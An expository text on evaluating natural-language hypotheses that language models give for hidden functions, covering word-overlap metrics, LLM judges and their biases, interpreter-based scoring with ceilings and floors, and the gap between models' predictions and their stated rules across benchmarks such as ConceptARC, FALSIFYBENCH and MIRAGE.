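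Some rules are hard to code. "Return 1 if the sentence sounds polite" is easy to state and fairly easy to apply, but a short program can only approximate it with lists of words and special cases. A grader who accepts only code will give a low score to a model that has understood the rule, and a length penalty will lower that score further.

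## Grading a hypothesis written in plain language

A computer can't run a rule stated in words, so unless someone else applies the rule to new inputs, a reader has to decide whether it means the same as the hidden function. The reader usually compares the rule with a reference, the tester's own description of the function. This can be done by counting shared words, having a person score the rule against a rubric, or asking an LLM to judge.

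### Four answers to the threshold problem

Take the threshold function again, with whole numbers from 0 to 99 as inputs. Suppose the reference is "It gives 1 if the number is greater than 58, and 0 otherwise". A simple measure of word overlap is

overlap = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

Suppose also that a human marker gives 3 points for a rule that is right on every allowed input, 2 for the right kind of rule with a wrong detail, 1 for the general idea, and 0 for anything else. The last column shows what a careful judge should reply when asked whether the answer and the reference are equivalent.

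| Answer | Word overlap | Rubric | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: "It gives 1 if the number is greater than 58, and 0 otherwise." | 100% | 3 | Yes |
| Reworded: "Everything up to 58 produces 0; anything from 59 upwards produces 1." | 24% | 3 | Yes |
| Vague: "It gives 1 if the number is large, and 0 otherwise." | 83% | 1 | No |
| Wrong at the boundary: "It gives 1 if the number is at least 58, and 0 otherwise." | 85% | 2 | No |

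Word overlap scores the correct but reworded answer far below two wrong ones. The rubric ranks the answers correctly, but the grader still has to choose a pass mark, and a pass mark of 2 would accept the answer with the boundary error.

An attentive reader will spot the error in "at least 58" at once, whereas a tester needs 299 random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. But the reader needs to remember that the inputs are whole numbers, since the reworded answer is correct only for those.

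The vague answer is the hardest to grade. Interpreting "large" as "above 50" gives eight wrong outputs, while interpreting it as "above 58" gives none. A judge that can see the reference may assume that "large" means "above 58", although the answer doesn't include that number.

### How poorly word overlap tracks quality

In *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) measured how well word overlap agrees with human marking. They collected 1,200 pairs of facts and rules. For example, a model should infer from descriptions of the Venus flytrap, pitcher plants and sundews that a carnivorous plant probably has a trapping structure. One author marked rules written by GPT-J, an early open model, on whether they were consistent with the facts, true of the world, more general than the facts, and not trivial. The human score was the product of the four marks.

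METEOR and BLEU, two measures of word overlap developed for machine translation, had correlations of 0.29 and 0.24 with this score. METEOR therefore accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the human scores. Yang and colleagues still consider METEOR useful for a quick first check, partly because such measures do even worse on dialogue, but they prefer human marking. One difficulty is that several very different rules can be true of the same facts, so a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

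Human markers also find some rules hard to grade. Given facts about durian and two other fruits, the system proposed that a fruit with a strong smell probably tastes good, which Yang and colleagues classed as only partly correct. They classed another of its rules, that green land probably contains forests, as correct but uninformative. A rubric that allows only "right" and "wrong" can't describe either rule well.

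### The ConceptARC study

Beger, Yi and colleagues graded thousands of stated rules by hand for *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026). They used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC with 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". As in ARC, each task has a few demonstrations (example pairs of input and output grids) and a new input.

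The study covers OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025 and since superseded. Each model had to state the rule in words and give the output grid in the same reply. The models received the grids as digits, one for each colour, in the text setting and as images in the visual setting. The human answers came from an earlier study, whose participants also worked from images.

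Beger and colleagues compared each rule with the task designers' own and sorted it into one of three classes:

- **Correct-intended:** The rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the designers had in mind.
- **Correct-unintended:** The rule fits the demonstrations but relies on some other pattern.
- **Incorrect:** The rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations, so it was graded correct-unintended, although it gave the wrong grid for the new input. o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects. It was graded incorrect because it failed on at least one demonstration.

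One member of the team classified each rule, a second reviewed the decision, and the team discussed any disagreement. To test how much the classes depended on who was marking, four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8 per cent of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

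κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each class. The average kappa was 0.70, which implies a chance agreement of about 49 per cent. By the usual conventions this is substantial agreement, but two annotators still disagreed on roughly one rule in seven, so small differences between models mean little.

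The table shows results for models with a medium reasoning budget and the ability to run Python. The first two columns of figures are shares of all 480 tasks, and the last is a share of the correct grids only. The shares of intended rules in the text setting were calculated from the study's published percentages.

| Solver and setting | Right grid | Intended rule | Right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
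|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 18.6% |
| o3, visual | 29.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual | 5.8% | 23.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, visual | 6.9% | 14.4% | 39.4% |
| Humans, images | 73.0% | unknown | 7.3% |

In the text setting, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than the human participants. But about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of the humans' correct grids. Grid scores are also misleading for comparing models, because o3 scored 20 points higher than Claude but stated the intended rule only as often. Formatting explains a little of the gap in grid scores, because accepting grids in formats other than the one requested would have raised Claude's score to 59.2 per cent.

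In the visual setting, the models did worse on their grids than on their stated rules, often because they had worked out the rule but couldn't read the picture accurately. o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0 per cent of tasks but produced the right grid in only 29.2 per cent. Beger and colleagues found errors such as misjudging the size of a grid, putting an object slightly out of place or confusing two colours in 49 per cent of the o3 answers they could assess and 77 per cent of the Gemini answers.

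The comparison with people is less secure than the one between models. Of the rules that people gave with correct grids, 18.8 per cent were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving these out raises the human share of unintended and incorrect rules from 7 to 9 per cent. If all the missing or unclear rules had been unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than the headline figures. The earlier study also collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong, and its participants saw colours, so they could not have been misled by digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they worked from the text version.

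A model's rule for a particular task also varied from run to run. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the text tasks three times, without Python. The overall share of rules in each class hardly changed, but a model's rule fell in the same class all three times on only 54 to 56 per cent of the tasks. The overall shares therefore describe a model's general tendencies but are a poor guide to how it will approach any one task.

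A model might also state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each output grid matched the rule stated with it, whether or not the grid was correct. The two matched in 92 to 98 per cent of the cases they examined, depending on the model and setting. The stated rules were therefore probably related to the grids, though a match doesn't prove that the model used the rule to produce the grid.

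### Whether an unintended rule is an error

The 27 per cent figure for o3 combines the 21 per cent of its correct grids that came with an unintended rule and the 6 per cent that came with an incorrect one. Beger and colleagues don't regard unintended rules as incorrect, only as different from the ones the designers had in mind.

There is a good case for this. The demonstrations fitted Gemini's sorting rule as well as the designers' rule. The designers could have ruled out Gemini's rule with one more demonstration, in which the top and bottom objects were the largest. It also seems unfair to give a model digits and then blame it for treating them as numbers. As Goodman argued with "grue", which rule looks natural depends on the vocabulary one starts from. People also sometimes want an AI system to find unfamiliar rules. Beger and colleagues give the example of finding new patterns in protein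 sequences.

The case against is that Chollet designed ARC for solvers that share basic human ideas about objects, number and space, and that prefer simple combinations of those ideas to complicated ones. The demonstrations only have to identify the rule for a solver of that kind. People do seem to find the intended rules, since at least one participant stated the intended rule in 476 of the 480 tasks. A rule based on colour codes also depends on the tester's arbitrary numbering of the colours, so renumbering them could change the rule's answer for the same picture.

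In the study, unintended rules did much worse on the new inputs, which strengthens this case. Based on the published percentages, o3 stated an intended rule in about 275 text tasks and got 264 of those grids right (96 per cent). It stated an unintended rule in about 137 tasks and got 76 right (55 per cent). Harder tasks may lead to both odd rules and more mistakes, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Still, many of the unintended rules probably failed to predict a held-out output, which is an ordinary standard that does not depend on what the designers had in mind.

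Some incorrect rules would have passed any test in the set. In one task, the solver had to pick out the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping ones. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule worked on the demonstrations and would have worked on the task's other test inputs, but it would fail on a pile whose bottom shape was mostly visible.

Beger and colleagues also ran a small test of how much a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle unchanged. In two runs on the original ARC's public evaluation set, the model's accuracy was 77 and 81 per cent with digits but 63 and 67 per cent with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23 per cent to 17 and 13 per cent. They suspect that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model too closely to the digits.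 The scores alone don't show whether the model was relying on numerical shortcuts or just found grids of punctuation harder to read.

Whether to mark an unintended rule as wrong depends on what the score is meant to show. An unintended rule counts against the claim that a model reasons with humanlike concepts, but not against the narrower claim that it can find a rule that fits the evidence, since the flaw there is in a test that allowed several such rules. Reporting unintended and incorrect rules separately lets readers judge either claim.

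### LLM judges in rule-discovery games

Beger and colleagues went through 5,760 model replies and write that this kind of marking would be hard to scale up. An LLM judge is much cheaper. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) relied on one for their main results in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave eight models transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games. Some of the rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts one square diagonally. The models had to state the rules in words and made no predictions. GPT-4o then judged three times whether the model's version of each rule meant the same as the true one, and the majority verdict counted.

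Most models scored above 90 per cent on the ordinary rules. On the special rules, the four models that reason at length before answering did worse than the other four. For one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55 and 65 per cent, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25 per cent. Jin and colleagues attributed many of the failures to misplaced arithmetic, such as treating card suits or chess pieces as numbers.

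Some of the judge's published verdicts are debatable. The true rule for the chess piece above lets it move any number of squares before the diagonal shift. GPT-4o accepted "The piece moves straight and then one square diagonally", which doesn't mention the distance. In the dice game, a pair beats certain other rolls if the third die differs from it by exactly one. GPT-4o rejected an answer that left out that condition. Both decisions are defensible, but a stricter marker would have failed both answers.

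Taking the majority of three votes reduces only random errors. If a judge errs 10 per cent of the time, independently on each vote, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. But three votes are no better than one if the judge reads an ambiguous phrase generously every time.

Jin and colleagues' finding about reasoning probably doesn't hold in general. Three of their four reasoning models were small versions, so size may explain part of the gap. Jhaveri and colleagues controlled for size in their version of Wason's task by switching reasoning on and off in the same models. Reasoning raised the success rate from 6 to 21 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 23 to 34 per cent for Qwen3-14B and from 33 to 41 per cent for Qwen3-32B. The tasks differ, though, because only Jhaveri and colleagues' models could choose their own tests.

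### Easier checking in FALSIFYBENCH

A tester can make the judge's job easier by choosing rules with clear boundaries and short names. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) does this with WordNet, a database that arranges English words into nested categories. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the player starts with three examples from a narrower category within it, such as vertebrates (pocketed bat, skimmer and tarsier). In each of its 20 turns, the player can either test three more items or guess the rule. A wrong guess doesn't end the game.

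The benchmark has 100 games and five hidden categories: animal, artifact, body part, food and plant. In June 2026, GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 per cent of its games, the most of the 12 models. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without extended reasoning, won 41 per cent, and GPT-5-Nano won 12 per cent. As with Wason's students, the models that more often tested items outside their current hypothesis tended to do better.

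The nested categories allow a more informative grade than right or wrong. If the rule is "animal", then "mammal" is too narrow, "living thing" is too broad, "carnivore" partly overlaps with it (some plants eat insects) and "mineral" does not overlap at all. The same labels work for the threshold function, where "at least 58" is too broad by one number. Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini assign these labels to the player's hypothesis at every test. Most hypotheses were too narrow, as the design intended. In lost games, a larger share only partly overlapped with the rule, so these players had often guessed categories outside the sequence from narrow to broad.

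Even with such simple rules, some models were unreliable judges. Each model judged its own guesses in a separate session that showed it only the rule and the guess. A person then checked one guess from each game, using WordNet to settle doubtful cases. Most judges agreed with the person 85 to 95 per cent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.34 for Mistral-Small-24B to 0.98 for GPT-5.2-Chat. A poor judge can have high raw agreement when most guesses are wrong. If nine in ten are wrong, a judge that rejects every guess is right 90 per cent of the time but has a kappa of zero.

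A lenient judge is more of a problem when players can guess repeatedly. Llama-4-Maverick made about seven guesses per game. At that rate, a judge that accepts 5 per cent of wrong guesses gives a player a 30 per cent chance of an undeserved win. Jhaveri and colleagues allowed 45 guesses, over which a judge that accepted 1 per cent of wrong guesses would pass 36 per cent of players who never found the rule. Qwen3-8B without reasoning succeeded only 6 per cent of the time, so their judge must have accepted less than 1 per cent of its wrong guesses, unless the model kept repeating the same few.

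### Lenient and harsh judges

Most of the direct evidence on judges' errors comes from other kinds of grading, and it shows errors in both directions. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts and found four of them too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge was too harsh on answers to legal questions. It disagreed with the human markers by failing 10.8 per cent of all answers and by passing only 0.9 per cent. Some of the answers it failed were accurate but underspecified.

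Two judges can err in opposite directions on the same task. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a check of 100 verdicts from each judge on school mathematics problems. Gemma-2-27b had a false positive rate of 15 per cent and no false negatives, while GPT-4o had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10 per cent. All the errors involved units, so the judges seem to have differed on whether to accept an answer like "5" when the reference was "5 metres".

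Judges may also supply what an answer leaves out. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof in which a model drew a conclusion without citing the rule that justified it. A formal checker rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it. A judge could similarly accept "It gives 1 if the number is large" by filling in how large the number must be.

The rubric can matter as much as the judge. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models could spot answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. Two models appeared to catch 62 and 76 per cent of the bad answers when any reported fault counted, but only between 24 and 33 per cent when they had to name the replaced clause and give the right reason. The stricter standard was also harder to apply, with a human marker and the scoring program agreeing on only 35 of 50 replies.

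If people mark a sample of the answers as well, the grader can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Let a be the true share of correct answers, r the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

observed score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w,

and so

a = (observed score − w) / (1 − r − w).

If the judge accepts every correct hypothesis (r = 0) and 15 per cent of wrong ones (w = 0.15), a model that is right 20 per cent of the time scores 32 per cent, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 83 per cent. The lenient judge raises the weaker model's score more, so the gap between the two shrinks from 60 points to 51.

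This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) found that some judges favour their own family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly accepted proofs from Claude models more often than proofs from others, by 9.6 percentage points, and the difference for Gemini 3 Flash was 7.7 points. The grader should check the judge's error rate on each model's answers, and preferably choose a judge from a family that isn't being tested.

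Rule-discovery studies have often ignored that precaution. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the rules proposed by eight models, including GPT-4o itself, and every model in FALSIFYBENCH judged itself. In *Numberwang*, a pilot experiment from December 2024, eleven models tried to discover ten rules about lists of whole numbers. Claude 3.6 Sonnet was the judge, with instructions to be fairly lenient, which may have overstated success slightly, according to the write-up. It also came first, with four rules to the three found by OpenAI's o1-preview, so a single generous verdict could account for its lead.

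## Grading a hypothesis by how well others can apply it

A grader can test a stated hypothesis by giving it to an interpreter (a program, a person or another language model) and checking how well the interpreter predicts the hidden function's outputs. This way, the grader doesn't have to decide whether the hypothesis means the same as the function.

The interpreter gets the stated rule h and a held-out input, but none of the examples that the model saw. If I(h, x) is the interpreter's answer for the input x, and there are n held-out inputs, then

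score = (number of inputs where I(h, x) = f(x)) / n.

The formula contains no reference description, so wording affects the score only by changing the interpreter's answers. In the threshold example, "greater than 58" and "anything from 59 upwards produces 1" should lead to the same 100 answers and therefore the same score. As when it submits code, the model never sees the test inputs, but here it doesn't have to write a program.

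### From instruction induction to symbolic interpreters

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) named this score execution accuracy. They gave models five examples of a task and asked for the instruction behind them. The 24 tasks included finding a word's first letter, forming plurals and translating words. Each model wrote 100 instructions per task, from different sets of examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT then tried to follow each instruction on held-out inputs.

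Instructions written by InstructGPT had an average execution accuracy of 43.6, compared with 66.4 for instructions by people who had seen the same kind of examples. The original GPT-3 scored 6.5. It often wrote empty instructions such as "Write an output for every input", which scored some points on an automatic measure of similarity to human-written instructions. Their execution accuracy was usually almost zero because they don't specify what to do with the input.

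Qiu and colleagues tried stricter interpreters in 2023. They tested GPT-4 on four sets of tasks:

- ACRE: work out which objects set off a machine. The model sorts the objects into those that do, those that don't and those it can't determine, and a short program applies the list.
- MiniSCAN: translate commands in an invented language. The model writes grammar rules and a parser applies them.
- List Functions and MiniARC: transform lists of numbers or small grids. The model states a rule in words, a language model translates it into Python, and a computer runs the program.

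The table compares GPT-4's direct predictions with its rules. For "Refined rule," GPT-4 wrote five rules per round for up to three rounds. The interpreter tried them on the known examples, and GPT-4 saw where the best one had failed. Each cell gives raw accuracy, then task accuracy, which is the share of functions with every held-out output right.

| Tasks | Direct prediction | First rule | Refined rule |
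|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0% / 28.0% | 78.2% / 45.0% | 82.5% / 59.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7% / 0% | 77.0% / 46.0% | 93.3% / 85.0% |
| List Functions | 65.1% / 39.6% | 51.6% / 42.4% | 71.2% / 61.2% |
| MiniARC | 33.1% / 13.8% | 5.9% / 3.8% | 18.7% / 14.6% |

The first rule is the fairer comparison with direct prediction because neither had any feedback. On List Functions, the first rule had lower raw accuracy than direct prediction but slightly higher task accuracy. A computer applies the rule, so a correct rule gets every input right, while a wrong one can fail on nearly all of them.

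Qiu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was good at proposing rules and poor at applying them. Accuracy fell on all four sets when GPT-4 replaced the symbolic interpreter, and the drop was especially large on MiniSCAN. They found this puzzling because a person who has worked out a rule can normally use it. But applying a grammar by hand takes many steps, and people might make mistakes too. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the size of the drop is no guide to current models.

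### People who instruct other people

In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) used people to test written instructions for ARC tasks. One person, the describer, studied a task's example grids and wrote instructions. Another, the builder, saw only the instructions and a new input grid, and had to draw the output. The resulting collection is called LARC.

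Describers first had to solve the task from their own instructions, which they did about 75 per cent of the time. If a describer failed, the instructions were discarded. Builders drew the correct grid about 50 per cent of the time. Even so, 354 of the 400 tasks (88 per cent) had at least one description that a builder had followed successfully.

The 88 per cent is the share of tasks that at least one person managed to put into words, not a measure of how well a typical person does. Several people could attempt the same task, and describers could read earlier descriptions that had passed the self-check. The 50 per cent is a better comparison for a model that gets one attempt at stating a rule and one interpreter.

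### A scientist and a novice

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to functions with random noise. Its ten simulated environments range from the growth of sea cows to moral judgements about self-driving cars. A "scientist" model runs ten experiments and then explains its findings within a length limit. A "novice" model, always GPT-4o, reads the explanation and makes predictions without running any experiments.

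The table gives results with GPT-4o in both roles, when the scientist knew what the environment represented. A score of zero is no better than always guessing the average outcome, and lower scores are better.

| What the model predicts | Scientist before experiments | Scientist after ten experiments | Novice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people infected | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.08 |
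| Falcon population | 1.95 | −0.57 | −0.65 |
| Predator and prey populations | 0.38 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Students' exam answers | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| Survival after a mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Signal strength at a location | 0.30 | 0.59 | 4.75 |

For infections and falcons, the novice did about as well as the scientist. For exam answers, it did no better than a scientist who had run no experiments, so the explanation seems not to have helped. The last two rows are harder to interpret because the scientist's own predictions got worse after the experiments, so it may have had nothing useful to explain.

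Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the 4.75 has a margin of error of 4.51. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which reused seven of the environments, also reports that the novice test "gave very high variance results". Small differences between models on this measure therefore mean little.

### Choosing an output instead of producing one

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 hidden functions on numbers, strings and words. For functions on strings, a model had to describe the function both in code and in words. The benchmark ran the code on ten test inputs and compared its outputs with the hidden function's. For the description in words, an evaluator model saw three input–output pairs, one from the hidden function and two from other functions, and had to pick the one that matched the description. It did this ten times per function.

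GPT-4's descriptions of string functions scored 0.23 when written as code and 0.82 when written in words. The test of descriptions in words involves choosing among three pairs, so guessing would score 0.33, which is what the two Llama 2 models scored. Rescaling GPT-4's 0.82 so that guessing counts as zero gives (0.82 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.73, still far above 0.23.

Bugs in the code may explain some of the gap, but the multiple-choice test is also easier to pass, as Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a function reverses a word and then changes every *a* to *b*, so "apple" becomes "elppb". A model that noticed only the reversal would write a program that returns "elppa", but its description in words would still let the evaluator pick "elppb" over "APPLE" and "bpple". A tester could make the choice harder by including "elppa" among the options.

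### When the interpreter misapplies a good rule

A hypothesis may score low because the interpreter applies it badly. Acquaviva and colleagues gave 183 LARC tasks, all of which people had already solved by following descriptions, to a system that searched for programs in a specially built language. The system solved at most one task from the descriptions alone, and at most 22 when it could also check its programs against the example grids.

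The control is to give the interpreter the true rule. Honovich and colleagues did this with human-written instructions they had checked by hand, and used the score as an approximate ceiling. The same check can help choose an interpreter. Schwettmann and colleagues trained a version of Vicuna, a small open model, for the job and chose it over GPT-4 because it matched true descriptions to outputs more accurately.

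Giving a model the true rule also helps show whether it fails at inferring the rule or at applying it. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on altered rules of arithmetic. Most models given the rule and no examples could beat a model given 512 examples and no rule, so inferring the rule was the harder step. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) recommends pairing the two kinds of test for rules of human languages.

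If an interpreter succeeds with the true rule and fails with the model's stated rule, the stated rule is probably at fault. But the model may have found the right pattern and described it badly. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) argues that putting an insight into words can lose important details, and that each rewrite can lose more.

The control is harder to use when applying the rule takes expertise. *EurekaBench* (2026) has AI judges work out what a proposed scientific mechanism implies, and notes that the judges' scientific reasoning limits the evaluation.

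### When the interpreter repairs a bad rule

An interpreter can also inflate a hypothesis's score by correcting its errors. In the plurals task, InstructGPT often wrote "Add 's' to the end of each word". As the interpreter, it frequently gave the correct plural instead of following this instruction, turning "life" into "lives", so the instruction scored higher than it would have if applied literally.

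When the task was to put sentences into the passive, InstructGPT usually gave the instruction to swap the subject and the object, which is incomplete. GPT-3's instructions scored higher, though they had nothing to do with the task. About a quarter of them read "The friend wrote the following output:", which apparently prompted the interpreter to rephrase sentences in the passive. But the interpreter didn't always make up for a flawed instruction. When the task was to give a word's opposite and the instruction was "Reverse the input", it spelled the word backwards.

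A hypothesis can rely on the interpreter's knowledge and still be correct. "Write the plural" is a correct answer, even though it leaves every irregular noun to the interpreter. "Add 's'" is wrong because following it exactly would produce "lifes". A tester can catch this kind of error by having a program apply the rule literally, or by using invented words whose plurals the interpreter can't know.

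The more general control is to see how well the interpreter does without a rule. This control has proved very important in research on whether an explanation helps someone predict an AI model's outputs, a property called simulatability. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models had to predict how a text classifier would label new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. With only the task description and the class names, the predictors scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding explanations usually made little difference.

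Another useful comparison is to give the predictor a wrong rule. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model forecast how planned changes would affect machine-learning experiments. The model saw a description of each experiment alone, with an AI-written explanation, or with an explanation written for another experiment. In 72 experiments on predicting the effects of chemicals, the average errors were 0.0206, 0.0204 and 0.0202 respectively, so neither explanation clearly helped. The borrowed explanations came from closely matched experiments, so they may have contained much the same information. In a separate test, an explanation the researchers wrote from the known mechanism did reduce the error, which suggests that the model could use a good explanation.

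Both kinds of AI-written explanation also made repeated forecasts more consistent, but not clearly more accurate. So an interpreter's consistent answers may mean that the rule is clear, but not necessarily that it is right.

Using several interpreters guards against the quirks of any single one. Three of the four predictors that Poché and colleagues compared gained slightly from explanations, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. As with LLM judges, at least one interpreter should come from a different model family than the model being tested. Honovich and colleagues recognised that InstructGPT might favour its own instructions, but found no other model that followed instructions as well.

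### Setting a ceiling and a floor

The true-rule and no-rule scores can be combined with the score for the stated rule:

adjusted score = (stated rule − no rule) / (true rule − no rule).

An adjusted score of 1 means the stated rule helped as much as the true one, and 0 means it didn't help at all. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same formula but assumes a ceiling of 100 per cent.

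Suppose an interpreter applies each rule to all 100 inputs of the threshold function and makes three slips per rule. With the true rule, it gets 97 right. The rule "at least 58" is also wrong on the input 58, so it scores 96. For "It gives 1 if the number is large", the interpreter takes "large" to mean above 50, which adds eight errors and lowers the score to 89.

The floor depends on what else the interpreter knows. If it knows only that the outputs are 0 and 1, it might always answer 0 and get 59 right. If it also knows that the function changes from 0 to 1 at some point, it might guess that the change happens at 50. That guess is wrong for the nine inputs from 50 to 58, so with three slips the interpreter scores 88.

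| What the interpreter receives | Right out of 100 | Adjusted score, floor of 59 | Adjusted score, floor of 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 97 | 100% | 100% |
| "At least 58" | 96 | 97% | 89% |
| "Large" | 89 | 79% | 11% |
| No rule | 59 or 88 | 0% | 0% |

The vague rule looks fairly good compared with the lower floor but nearly worthless compared with the higher one. The higher floor is the right one if the interpreter had the same background information when it applied the stated rules. But it leaves only nine points between floor and ceiling, so one more mistake would change an adjusted score by 11 percentage points. The tester would need many more questions, preferably about inputs near the threshold.

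If the ceiling is barely above the floor, the adjusted score is useless, either because the interpreter can't apply even the true rule or because it predicts almost as well without it. The floor can also rise without any change in the quality of the rules. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave as its stated rules described. The accuracy of a predictor that never saw those rules rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent, which left less room for the rules to improve predictions.

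Adjusting for the no-rule score doesn't correct for every case in which an interpreter repairs a flawed hypothesis. An interpreter given the word "cat" and no instruction may not think of plurals, so its no-rule score will be low. The hypothesis "add 's'" is enough to suggest the task, and the interpreter can then use its knowledge of English to form plurals that the rule would get wrong. The adjusted score will still be too high, so it is worth including a literal interpreter.

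### When the message contains the examples

A model that hasn't found the rule can report its data instead of a hypothesis. After the seven threshold queries, it could write "50 gives 0, 75 gives 1, 62 gives 1, 56 gives 0, 59 gives 1, 57 gives 0 and 58 gives 0". A capable interpreter might work out the threshold from this and get every output right, even though the model never found the rule.

A length limit like BoxingGym's makes it harder for the model to pass on examples in place of a rule when there are hundreds of them. It does little here, because for many ciphers the seven results are shorter than an honest description would be. The tester can instead give the interpreter the raw examples and no rule. If the interpreter does as well with those as with the model's message, the score is no evidence that the model found anything. A program can also remove input–output pairs from the message,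 though this may remove a helpful illustration from a good rule. An interpreter that only carries out instructions, such as a parser, avoids the problem because it can't infer anything from examples.

A message can also give away the answers if the model writes a separate explanation for each test input. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) deals with this by separating the explanations that reveal the answer from those that don't, measuring how much the explanations help within each group, and averaging the two results. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions whether averaging solves the problem, especially when trivial explanations reveal the answer. In a hidden-function task, the tester can avoid such leaks by collecting one rule for the whole function before drawing the test inputs.

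## How often predictions and stated rules disagree

A tester who collects both a prediction and a stated rule for the same function can sort each case into one of four cells.

| | Stated rule right | Stated rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | The model found the rule and applied it, or reached the output some other way. | The wrong rule happens to fit this input, the model adjusted a similar example, it guessed, or it described a good rule badly. |
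| **Prediction wrong** | The model slipped in applying the rule or misread the input, or a lenient judge filled a hole in the rule. | The model never found the rule, or a formatting problem spoiled both answers. |

Both kinds of disagreement turned up among the grids and rules that models gave on ConceptARC.

Many studies publish only the two totals, which don't determine the four cells. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 predictions right and states 44 of the 100 rules correctly. It could have a right prediction and a wrong rule in anywhere from 35 to 56 cases, and a right rule and a wrong prediction in anywhere from 0 to 21. The prediction–statement gap, 35 points here, is the first count minus the second. Even when the gap is zero, there can be a lot of disagreement, since a model that scored 60 on both could have one answer right and the other wrong in as many as 80 cases.

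### Claude's 79 and 44 per cent

Those totals are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of five models that *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested on hidden functions over lists of digits. A function might add elements together, copy or swap them, overwrite them with a constant, or apply a formula such as 3x + 2. For example, [A, B, C] → [B + C, B + C, C] turns [3, 4, 7] into [11, 11, 7]. The model saw five examples. It had to write the rule in this notation in response to one prompt, and give the output for a new list in response to another. Each cell below gives the percentage of rules stated correctly, then the percentage of correct predictions.

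| Model | 3 elements | 5 elements | 8 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 / 79 | 22 / 65 | 24 / 46 |
| GPT-4 | 47 / 68 | 58 / 63 | 46 / 42 |
| GPT-4o | 41 / 68 | 35 / 58 | 33 / 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 / 30 | 23 / 20 | 16 / 9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 / 26 | 1 / 13 | 0 / 6 |

Li and colleagues also presented the functions as word problems, Python code and string puzzles. Across all four formats and three lengths, predictions scored higher than stated rules in 56 of the 60 comparisons and tied in one. Stated rules scored higher in the other three, which are in the table: GPT-4 on eight-element lists, and Llama 3 8B on five- and eight-element lists.

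Comparing these percentages slightly favours the predictions, because a wrong rule can still give the right output for some lists. Claude could score 79 per cent by applying only its stated rules if each of its wrong rules gave the right output for 62.5 per cent of lists (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.625 = 0.79). That rate seems high when all three numbers in an output must be right, but some wrong rules surely do work part of the time.

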